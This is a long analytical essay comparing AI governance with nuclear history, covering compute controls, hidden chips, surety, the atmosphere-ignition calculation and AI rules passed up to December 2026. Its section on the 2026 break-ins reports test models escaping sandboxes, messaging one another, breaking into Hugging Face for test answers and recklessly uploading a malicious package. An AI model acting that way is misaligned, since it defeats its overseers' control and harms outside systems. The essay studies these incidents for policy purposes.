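The chips already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI, a research group cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, estimates that companies have produced 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It could trace 15.7 million of them to an owner, but its survey of the largest data centres located only 15 per cent of the total. Intelligence agencies could presumably find many more, but Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million might remain unaccounted for. If those chips were all as fast as H100s and somebody managed to connect them, they could complete a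 run of 10²⁶ operations in about three days. The missing chips are almost certainly scattered among many owners, but a hidden project would need only a small share of them.

Data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or other large plant that looks out of place on such a small building. The cooling units of a 1,000-chip site look like those of a hospital or hotel, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. This was a single study using public information, so intelligence agencies may do better, but a government that disguised its cooling equipment could perhaps hide 10,000 chips, or even 100,000.

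Defenders of a treaty reply that a secret project also needs staff, electricity and supplies, any of which could reveal it. Whistleblowers and spies have exposed nuclear programmes that inspectors missed. These methods should work fairly well against a project with hundreds of employees, but a small team with a few hundred chips would leave much less evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the amount of computing needed falls.

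### Models that already exist

Safeguards on chips cannot recover a finished model once somebody has copied it. O'Keefe would therefore require strong cybersecurity, and Belfield wants developers to meet stricter standards as their models become more dangerous. According to Belfield, no company in 2024 had security likely to stop organised cybercriminals, let alone a state.

Supporters of compute controls can reply that a stolen model still needs chips to run on. A thief with a few chips could run only a few copies, while a large data centre could run many thousands. Restricting chips would therefore limit some dangers that depend on many copies, such as automated research on a huge scale. It would give less protection against a model that could explain how to make a biological weapon, because one copy might be enough.

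Limits on training also miss abilities that appear when people run a model. Since 2024, developers have made models more capable by letting them reason for longer before they answer, which uses more computing after training. Daley therefore regards training compute as a useful warning sign for now, but not a permanent measure of ability. Inspectors could also monitor how people run models, but this would mean monitoring ordinary commercial use and seeing far more private information.

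Scher and colleagues use this problem to argue for stopping early. Their proposed treaty would leave small groups of chips unmonitored because they consider today's models safe enough for people to keep. Sixteen H100s can already run DeepSeek-R1. If developers trained a model that could do much of the work of building superintelligence before stopping, this exemption would let anyone with a stolen copy and $500,000 of chips run it without inspectors knowing.

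## Where does the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons break down?

AI differs from nuclear weapons in many ways, but a difference matters to the argument from the bomb only if it makes one of the argument's claims more or less likely to be true of AI. In the table, "stronger" means that a claim fits AI better than it fitted the bomb, and "weaker" means that it fits AI worse.

| Difference from the bomb | Inevitability | Normalisation | Late regulation |
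|---|---|---|---|
| AI has many profitable uses | Stronger: sales can pay for it in peacetime | Stronger: people come to rely on it | Stronger: rules threaten useful products |
| Companies build it | Mixed: there are more builders, but governments can stop them | Little effect | Weaker: legislators can see the work and do not run it |
| Companies release it to the public | Stronger: rivals can build on released models | Stronger: the product becomes familiar | Mixed: faults show early, but nobody can recall copies |
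| Its value and effects grow gradually | Weaker: coming second still pays | Stronger: each step looks small | Stronger: no single event forces a decision |
| It may act on its own | Weaker: builders endanger themselves | Unclear: misbehaviour may alarm people or become routine | Unclear: after a loss of control, rules might never come |
| Nobody can calculate the worst outcome | Stronger: no result can tell builders to stop | Stronger: people may mistake luck for safety | Stronger: lawmakers do not know what to forbid |

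These judgements are rough, and several are open to dispute. But ten of the eighteen entries are "stronger" and only three are "weaker", so someone who rejects the nuclear comparison may end up more pessimistic about AI.

### A product with many uses

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued in AI Frontiers in June 2025 that AI is far more general than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and people debating it keep returning to weapons. Horowitz and Kahn expect most uses of AI to be by businesses, and armed forces to use it largely for tasks such as supporting decisions.

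This makes it harder to imagine AI in general going unbuilt. The US government needed a world war to justify the cost of the Manhattan Project, but a company can justify a data centre by the sales it expects. AI also becomes harder to regulate as hospitals, offices and software firms come to depend on it.

Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that peaceful and military nuclear work are separate enough for governments to permit one and forbid the other. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium, and its operators need not extract plutonium from the used fuel. An AI system that helps chemists find new drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and it has no separate harmful function that a legislature could ban. Peaceful and military nuclear work are harder to separate than Klyman and Piliero suggest, since India made plutonium for a bomb in a civilian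 reactor, but nuclear regulators can still use the distinction.

Commercial value is a weaker reason to think that superintelligence is inevitable. A ban on training beyond some level would still let companies earn money from their existing products. However, nobody knows where to set the limit, and the next profitable model may be much like the last one.

Horowitz and Kahn make another argument in AI Frontiers that weakens the inevitability claim. Even a crude nuclear bomb changes how other countries treat its owner, whereas the value of AI rises with its performance. A country with the second-best models still gets much of the benefit, so it has less reason to panic about losing a race. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might make the race winner-take-all again by giving its creator a lasting advantage, although they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Their argument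 is therefore more reassuring about existing AI than about the kind that worries people most.

### Companies instead of governments

In February 2026 more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks met in Washington to discuss what AI policy could learn from the nuclear age. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), several of them thought that invoking the Manhattan Project obscured the most important fact about AI, that the US government is not its main builder. Of the notable machine-learning models built in 2023, Klyman and Piliero count 51 from companies and two from governments.

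The number of companies building AI supports the inevitability claim, because one can continue after the others stop. But every company is subject to a government, and nobody had such authority over the United States in 1945. The defence analyst Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, notes that Abraham Lincoln took over the telegraph network in the Civil War and the US government took control of merchant shipping in the Second World War. Rehman is discussing a future war in which the government compels AI companies to help, but a government able to do that could presumably also order them to stop.

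Private development also makes early rules easier. Congress could not regulate a secret bomb project, but AI companies advertise their models, and the officials who would regulate those models do not build them. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. Governments may still waste the opportunity. People at the Washington meeting complained that policymakers often do not understand current models well enough to write precise rules.

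Rebecca Gibbons compares the head of an AI company to an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. In War on the Rocks in September 2026, she pointed out that voters choose the president, Congress can impeach one, and officers can refuse an order that breaks the laws of war. A chief executive who decides to release a dangerous model answers to investors. Gibbons may overstate the contrast a little, since company boards can dismiss chief executives. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but this check was not very strong, as he was back within days after staff and investors objected.

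### Guarding a warhead and releasing a model

The US Defense Department uses the word "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control". Soldiers guard the warheads, and other systems prevent anyone from setting one off without permission. Gibbons contrasts this with the business model of AI companies, which depends on getting their products to as many people as fast as possible. She mentions some modest exceptions, such as Anthropic's decision to share Claude Mythos 5 at first only with trusted users, who could repair the software weaknesses it found.

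A company that sells access to an AI model through its own computers can cut off a customer or withdraw the product, but it gives up that control if it publishes the model for download. Klyman and Piliero point out that users can then remove the safeguards easily and cheaply by training the model a little further. Intelligence agencies have a fair chance of noticing reactors, fuel and centrifuges crossing a border, but little chance of noticing every download.

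Public release therefore weakens the late-regulation claim in one way and strengthens it in another. Millions of users will find faults that a secret laboratory might miss, which gives lawmakers earlier evidence. But lawmakers cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. By contrast, the Baruch Plan of 1946 could propose collecting every atomic bomb in the world because the United States had all of them.

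Keeping a model on the company's own computers does not fully solve the problem either. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a sealed test environment. Gibbons concludes from this incident that surety is much easier to achieve for warheads than for advanced AI.

### No single explosion

The bombing of Hiroshima showed the world in a single day that atomic bombs existed and what they could do. Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to that destruction, and hope that governments will not need a similar catastrophe before they regulate AI. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar, suggests in an essay published by the Federation of American Scientists that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment". It could spread as electricity and aviation did, improving gradually while companies and armies adapt.

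*Today’s AI Threat*, an essay from CISAC, a Stanford centre for research on international security, compares AI to nuclear winter instead of nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests in countries that no bomb had touched. The essay argues that AI already disrupts societies through similarly complicated chains of effects, as disinformation spreads distrust and fake images weaken people's shared sense of what is real. It warns that treating AI as a sudden, all-or-nothing threat could encourage the kind of thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

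Scientists described nuclear winter only in the early 1980s, nearly forty years after Hiroshima. People may similarly write rules for AI before anyone has thought of its most serious effect.

Governments might be slow to recognise even a sudden breakthrough in AI. In 1949 American aircraft collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test. Some officials still doubted that the Soviet Union had the bomb, and Panda says Truman seemed not to believe it for years. Rehman expects superintelligence to leave no trace comparable to those particles.

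Gradual change makes normalisation more likely, because nobody has to choose between accepting and rejecting the whole danger at once. It probably also delays regulation. Governments agreed on several nuclear treaties within a few years of an alarming event, and they might have taken longer without such events.

Regulating late would also do less damage if AI's harms were gradual. A country can respond to disinformation after it has become a problem, though it may respond badly. Rhodes describes a similar process, in which societies slowly surround a new technology with controls. The argument applies much less to a loss of control that comes suddenly after years of gradual improvement in AI.

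### A weapon that acts by itself

Rehman sees nuclear security as ultimately about controlling people, through locks, treaties and chains of command. AI safety is also about controlling a system that might outwit the people who built it. Nothing in nuclear history resembles this problem. Even the doomsday machine people feared in the Cold War, which would have launched weapons automatically, was a simple device with no aims of its own.

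This difference undermines some of the more hopeful lessons of the nuclear age. Deterrence works on leaders who want their countries to survive, and the taboo on nuclear use works on people who care what others think of them. Neither would necessarily restrain an AI system pursuing an aim that its makers did not intend. Because the eighty-one years without nuclear war reflect how people behave when they hold nuclear weapons, they provide very little evidence of how such a system would behave.

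Fear of losing control of AI weakens the inevitability claim, because it gives even the leading country a reason to hold back. Regulation usually follows harm, but with AI it might not. The American government could still decide what to do with its bombs after Hiroshima, whereas after a serious loss of control over AI, nobody might be able to enforce new rules.

### Could the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

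In 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. Edward Teller raised the fear there that the bomb could set off fusion in the atmosphere, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). Air is mostly nitrogen. If an explosion made it hot enough, nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy, which might heat the surrounding air until it fused too.

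Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described what followed in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer was alarmed and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated how likely two nitrogen nuclei were to react and found it "incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski studied the question much more thoroughly at Los Alamos. By the first test in July 1945, Enrico Fermi was jokingly taking bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe said that his only worry that day was whether a part he had helped to design would work.

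Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a 1946 report, which stayed classified until 1973, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. They asked whether burning air would gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. The answer depends on a ratio that they called the safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

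"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) calculates a safety factor, the ratio of the rate at which burning air would lose energy to the rate at which fusion would produce it. If this ratio is above 1 at every temperature, the fire goes out. Where the physics was uncertain, the paper makes the more dangerous assumption. For example, it assumes that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they come close enough to touch, and that each fusion releases as much energy as any likely reaction could. Even so, the factor never falls below about 1.6, which it reaches at over 100 billion degrees.

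No bomb could have made the air that hot. Fast particles from the reaction would travel about 57 metres before giving up their energy, so the explosion would have to heat the air at least that far in every direction. That would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of material, whereas only about one kilogram of uranium split in the Hiroshima bomb. If a larger region did become hot enough, its electrons would pass extra energy to the escaping light, and the region would cool faster.

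The report concluded that a self-sustaining reaction was unlikely at any temperature. It left open a remote possibility that the air would burn in some more complicated way, and recommended further work because the argument was complex and its experimental basis was poor.

In a public article that March, Bethe (1946) was more confident. He wrote that an atomic bomb heated the surrounding air or water to around a million degrees, while at the centre of an ordinary star, at 20 million degrees, even the most important reactions took millions of years to use up their fuel. He denied that he was stretching the theory too far, because the nuclei around a bomb had less energy than those physicists studied in the laboratory, and he trusted the theory much more at lower energies than at higher ones. He still wanted a fresh calculation before anyone tested an improved bomb.

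The story became famous in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. In the version quoted by Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, but the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe replied in the 1970s that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, because many of Compton's quotations closely match his 1956 memoir.

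If Compton did have such a limit, the episode counts slightly against the inevitability claim. The leaders of the bomb project looked for a reason to stop, and they might have found one if the physics calculations had come out differently.

### Can AI developers do a similar calculation?

AI developers cannot currently calculate the risks of superintelligence in advance. Scaling laws let them estimate how much a larger model's prediction error will fall, but nobody can work out from that estimate whether the model will be able to design a virus or evade its supervisors. The Federation of American Scientists describes the science of testing frontier models as nascent, and the models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. A model may also be capable of more than it does in a test.

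Developers can partly bound what a model could do. The number of chips in a data centre caps how many copies of a model can run there, and a model that fails at every step of making a weapon, even with expert help, is unlikely to enable a beginner to make one. These arguments become weaker as models improve. Bethe could reason from high energies, which physicists had studied, down to lower ones. People trying to predict what superintelligence would do have to reason upwards from less capable systems, and they have no equivalent of the stars to check their answer against.

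Predictions based on good physics can still be badly wrong. The designers of the Castle Bravo test in 1954 assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the bomb's fuel, would add little to the explosion. It added a great deal, and the bomb was two and a half times as powerful as expected. An error that large could have eliminated a safety factor of 1.6 if that had been the only protection. The atmosphere was safe for several separate reasons, including that the bomb produced far too little heat to ignite it, and a convincing safety case for AI would probably need several too.

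Amodei's 25 per cent chance of things going very badly is more than 80,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Amodei's is a personal guess and may cover outcomes well short of extinction. Neither Amodei nor people who think the risk is negligible have a calculation that could show them to be wrong.

### Does a useful comparison have to be a close one?

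Hatz accepts most of the differences that critics list and still thinks the comparison worthwhile. The 43 works in her review deal with four problem areas:

- **Early development:** how people tried to control nuclear technology in its first years, when its future was uncertain.
- **International security:** how rivals compete and deter one another. One model combines the fears behind an arms race with the rewards of a patent race, and finds that spending more on safety can raise the overall risk by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner.
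- **International institutions:** whether agreements or bodies such as the IAEA could work for AI.
- **Safety rules at home:** how countries regulate nuclear power stations, who pays for accidents, and how operators report them.

Hatz finds that these authors use the comparison in three ways, none of which requires the technologies to match closely. They borrow concepts, such as deterrence and stability, to describe what rivals do. They also use it to identify what is likely to fail, and differences between the technologies can help with this, as when a method for counting plutonium doesn't work on software. Finally, they use it to make bold proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered putting all dangerous atomic work under an international body.

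A permissive action link is an electronic lock that stops anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. Some American officials want an equivalent for AI, a safety device that a country would be glad for its rivals to have. According to Hatz, Jeffrey Ding studied American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and found that sharing complicated devices required close cooperation and a lot of trust, because explaining them could reveal secrets. This is useful to know even if AI does not resemble a nuclear weapon.

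Hatz's defence is partly persuasive, but it can protect bad uses of the comparison as well as good ones. If a comparison can be useful without close similarity, no difference can count against it. Nuclear history also lends respectability to the bold proposal for an AI Manhattan Project. Hatz notes that scholars tend to reject "arms race", another nuclear concept, as a description of AI competition as a whole because AI is not a specific weapon. So these scholars do require similarity when someone uses a nuclear concept to describe AI.

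Hatz's review included only works that engaged with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI. Authors who thought the comparison useless had little reason to write such a work. The review can therefore show how scholars use the comparison, but not whether it has led them to better policies.

An analogy can suggest ideas even when two cases have little in common, but it supports a prediction only if they share whatever caused the original result. Rivals rejected the Baruch Plan partly because it seemed to favour the leading country. A plan to control AI could fail for the same reason, even though the technologies differ, because governments still distrust one another. Those technical differences do, however, count heavily against predicting that inspectors will catch cheats in AI as they do in the nuclear industry, because inspection depends on the technology itself.

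### An inference that fails and one that survives

Governments may well regulate AI late, as the late-regulation claim predicts, but because of these differences, the world's survival under late nuclear rules doesn't show that late rules will be good enough for AI. During the nuclear delay, a handful of governments kept the weapons under guard, everyone knew what the weapons could do, and none went off without somebody deciding to use it. None of these protections reliably applies to AI. Companies sell it widely, experts disagree about the worst outcome, and the system itself might cause harm without anyone deciding that it should.

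Ord's inference about secrecy still applies to AI. According to Hatz, he concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that developers should not put off safety research until just before they build very powerful AI. Even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, so the leader would have little time to make its system safe.

The differences between AI and the bomb make this inference stronger. A thief who copies a finished AI model has the product, whereas a spy with stolen bomb designs still had to obtain plutonium. Commercial laboratories are also harder to seal off than a remote wartime army base. Leads in AI have tended to be shorter than the American monopoly on the bomb.

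## Have rules on AI come before or after the harm?

Governments have written enough rules on AI to test the late-regulation claim. A rule can be late because people are already using the technology or because it has already done harm, and whether AI rules are late depends on which standard is used. The table covers the main rules up to 5 December 2026.

| Rule | What it addresses | Already in use? | Main trigger | Binding? |
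|---|---|---|---|---|
| US limits on chip exports, October 2022 | Advanced AI and supercomputing in China | Yes | Rivalry with China | Yes |
| China's generative AI rules, August 2023 | Chatbots and image generators | Yes | The success of ChatGPT | Yes, for services open to the public |
| EU duties on advanced models, August 2025 | Large-scale misuse and loss of control | Yes, but without a catastrophe | Forecasts of harm, and ChatGPT | Yes, with fines since August 2026 |
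| EU duties on high-risk uses, passed in 2024 | AI in hiring, lending and similar decisions | Yes | Fear of unfair or unsafe decisions | Not until December 2027 |
| US review of new models, June 2026 | Finding and exploiting software flaws | By about 50 organisations | Anthropic's Mythos | No |
| US licence order for two Anthropic models, June 2026 | The same | Yes | A reported way around the safeguards | Yes, for 18 days |
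| EU ban on sexual deepfakes, December 2026 | Fake sexual images of real people | Yes, widely | Harm already done | Yes |

### Europe's early rule and its delays

The EU's AI Act comes closest to contradicting the claim that regulation comes late. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But that draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and legislators wrote most of the rules for those models after ChatGPT appeared. Developers of the most advanced models must now assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including loss of control, cyberattacks and help with biological or nuclear weapons, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

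These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, before any of the break-ins described below. But the European Commission could not investigate or fine a developer until a year later. In the meantime, the Commission explains, its AI Office held technical talks with companies about how they were complying.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, but the AI Office has few people to impose them. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that it has 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The IAEA has far more inspectors and oversees a technology that changes much more slowly.

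The Act's rules on high-risk uses were meant to start in August 2026. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments. This fits the first half of the Collingridge dilemma, since the EU passed the rules before anyone had worked out in detail how companies should follow them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

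The same amending law added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. This ban clearly came after the harm. Lawmakers justified it in the text of the law by citing the "widespread use" of such systems, and the Commission had opened an investigation in January 2026 after such images spread on X, the social network whose Grok tool could make them. The ban took effect on 2 December, about eleven months after the investigation opened.

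### How Washington changed its mind

The United States had some early rules and dropped them. On its first day, the Trump administration revoked President Joe Biden's 2023 order on reporting large training runs, as the law firm Lewis Brisbois (2026) notes. The administration also decided not to enforce a January 2025 rule that restricted exports of model weights, the adjustable numbers that make up a trained model.

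Officials began to reconsider in April 2026, when Anthropic limited the release of Mythos because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The announcement caused alarm in Washington, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Trump signed his order on 2 June. By then about 50 organisations had Mythos, and Anthropic announced the same day that it would expand access to about 200, according to Mondaq.

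Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have advanced enough hacking abilities to qualify for review. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this system to create compulsory licences. An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days, but Trump was concerned that it would hold American companies back in competition with China, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026).

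Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a compulsory licence anyway, using export law to require Anthropic to get permission before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a version for the general public with stronger safeguards. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. The government had heard that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had revealed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find.

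The licence order was unusual because it was both binding and issued before any publicly known harm. But its legal basis was doubtful. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had said in three published opinions, the last in 2014, that using software remotely did not count as exporting it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the government did not publish the order, so outsiders learned about it largely from Anthropic.

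The department began making exceptions on 26 June. It ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic. A government with no law for blocking dangerous models may therefore still be able to block one, but it has to improvise. Anthropic objected to this order but supported a power to block unsafe models under a proper law.

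### Chips, and China's rules

American controls on chips have lasted much longer. The Commerce Department's rule of October 2022 restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, mainly to slow its military modernisation. Chinese companies could still rent such chips in data centres abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for chips in data centres that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power. These controls are more like non-proliferation rules than safety rules, because they limit who can build advanced AI but don't require American developers to be careful.

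China's rules mostly concern what AI services offer the public. Its regulation on deepfakes is dated 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services followed in August 2023. They forbid content that threatens state power or social stability, and require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion. Chinese regulators acted quickly, but they were responding to chatbots already in use, and they were more worried about political control than about humans losing control of AI. Article 2 of the measures exempts companies that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so a dangerous experiment inside a laboratory would not be covered.

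### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed several such experiments that had gone wrong. The most serious happened at OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards for the test and meant the models to work offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got onto the internet, shared what they found with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test.

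Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI connected it to its own tests on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed models exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant this was.

Anthropic then searched its records and found four cases in which its models had broken into real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The earliest case happened in January 2026, and nobody noticed it until August. A fifth incident happened in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet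 access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

At first Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures. After further study, it concluded that the models had dismissed strong evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In experiments that replayed the worst case, making the danger to real systems clearer did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign that the models had aims beyond their tasks or had tried to hide what they did.

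OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a warning shot. The incident was alarming and did some harm, but a warning shot, in the usual sense, must also make the danger clear enough to prompt action. The companies did act, though governments have done less. OpenAI paused some training, and in late August its largest planned run of one kind was still on hold.

### Did the incidents change the law?

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require large developers to keep the ability to restrict or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the events that could lead to such an order, including a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage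 through unintended conduct.

The incident probably caused this bill, or at least its timing. It also helped prompt the Stop Rogue AI Act, announced in September, whose sponsors cited Hugging Face as an example. The link to the Frontier Act, the most detailed of the proposals, is weaker. That bill would set up outside audits of AI developers and let the commerce secretary suspend work that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It was also introduced in July, but its sponsors had already circulated a draft in June. The break-in played no part in Europe's new powers, since the EU had fixed the date for them two years earlier.

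None of these bills has become law. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress could not rush, and that Trump the next day called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". In late November the Kill Switch Act was still in committee, and Lieu hoped to pass it before the new Congress met in January.

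Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) presents the case that the bill is a hasty reaction to a single event. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that by most accounts the system had done what it was directed to do. He doubted that a government order could stop a break-in quickly enough to matter, and warned that companies might do only the legal minimum. His first point looks weaker since OpenAI's August report, which quotes some of the models recognising that they had no permission to attack Hugging Face. His doubt about speed is more persuasive, because the models were inside Hugging Face's systems for days before OpenAI knew, and an official cannot order a company to stop a break-in that neither has noticed.

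The bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to outside users, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It might therefore not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in that inspired it, because the break-in began in a test and the model mainly responsible was never meant for release. Article 2 of Europe's Act similarly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Legislators have mostly written rules for products, but the clearest examples of models acting against their developers' intentions have come from laboratories.

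It is too soon to say that the warning has failed. Fewer than five months have passed since OpenAI's disclosure, whereas Washington and Moscow took eight months to agree on a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, and the test ban came more than nine years after Castle Bravo. But there may be less time to act on AI. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year. At that rate, it would roughly halve in eight months and fall nearly 20,000-fold in nine years.

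### Are such events too remote from daily life?

Voters may lose interest in a break-in that hurt a software company and that few of them would have noticed. Fallout stayed in the news because it was in wheat and milk. The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes supports this view. The victims were ordinary people, many of them women and children, and legislators acted within months, though they used the same law to postpone other rules. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a narrow ban on something almost everybody condemns is much easier to pass than a power to shut down a valuable product.

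But governments sometimes make rules because officials are frightened, even without public pressure. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline because the Cuban missile crisis had scared both governments, and it did not depend on years of public protest. Mythos seems to have had a similar effect on the Trump administration. In Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, says the head of the NSA confirmed that Mythos had broken into almost all the agency's classified systems within hours. The administration then reversed its policy without waiting for voters to demand it.

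This kind of pressure has so far produced a voluntary review and an order that lasted 18 days. Miotti thinks both fall far short, because they treat AI as a tool for hackers when the greater danger is superintelligence that nobody controls. The nuclear record partly supports the idea that officials' alarm tends to produce modest rules, since the hotline didn't require either side to give up a weapon. A rule that cost companies a great deal would probably need public support as well, and that support would be hard to sustain over break-ins alone.

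### The United Nations, Washington and Beijing

On 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for international safety standards. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted an agreement against using AI to make biological weapons, common tests for models, and a system for reporting serious incidents. Britain and France supported international action, and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and arrangements for emergencies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator and said countries should build their own institutions and share good practice (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

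In the Baruch Plan, the leading nuclear country proposed an international authority. The leading country in AI now opposes one, while its main rival, China, speaks in favour of more rules. China's position may be sincere, but China gives up little by taking it. A country that is behind has less to lose from limits on the most advanced models, and China did not have to say which inspections it would accept. The Soviet Union also campaigned against nuclear weapons while it was behind.

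Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at the White House the next day. Trump promised important discussions, and Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control. Hürriyet Daily News reported no agreement from the meeting. Such statements commit neither country to anything, but they are useful if officials follow them with technical talks, as they did before the test ban.

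UN secretary-general António Guterres called on countries to develop a framework for managing AI's risks within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. He was speaking at a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A year might be enough to set up a system of incident reports, which would require no country to give up a model, but it is very little time to agree on binding limits. The NPT took ten years from Ireland's first proposal, and Guterres cannot make the United States take part.

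### A secret held by two companies

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement, the companies said they had made their discoveries separately and had told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They said they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

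This resembles the physicists' secrecy over fission in 1939 and 1940. In both cases the discoverers decided that a result was too dangerous to publish, though no law required them to withhold it. But Szilard's circle wanted to tell physicists in friendly countries while keeping the work from Germany, and at first it had no government support. The AI companies went to their own government. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that American officials had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the findings were new and valid. Most people who rely on the affected cryptography know only that a problem exists.

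Szilard's first attempt failed because one group in Paris would not cooperate. The AI companies face a similar risk from any developer whose model finds the same weaknesses, and two companies have already found theirs independently. The announcement may also help others to look, much as Hiroshima showed every government that a bomb would work. Suppose five other developers could each find the weaknesses, with a 2 per cent chance every month. The chance that none of them does so within six months is

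(1 − 0.02)^(5 × 6) ≈ 55%

If the monthly chance is 10 per cent, this falls to about 4 per cent. These figures are invented, and another finder might keep quiet too. But a hostile government that kept quiet would be worse for everybody else than one that published.

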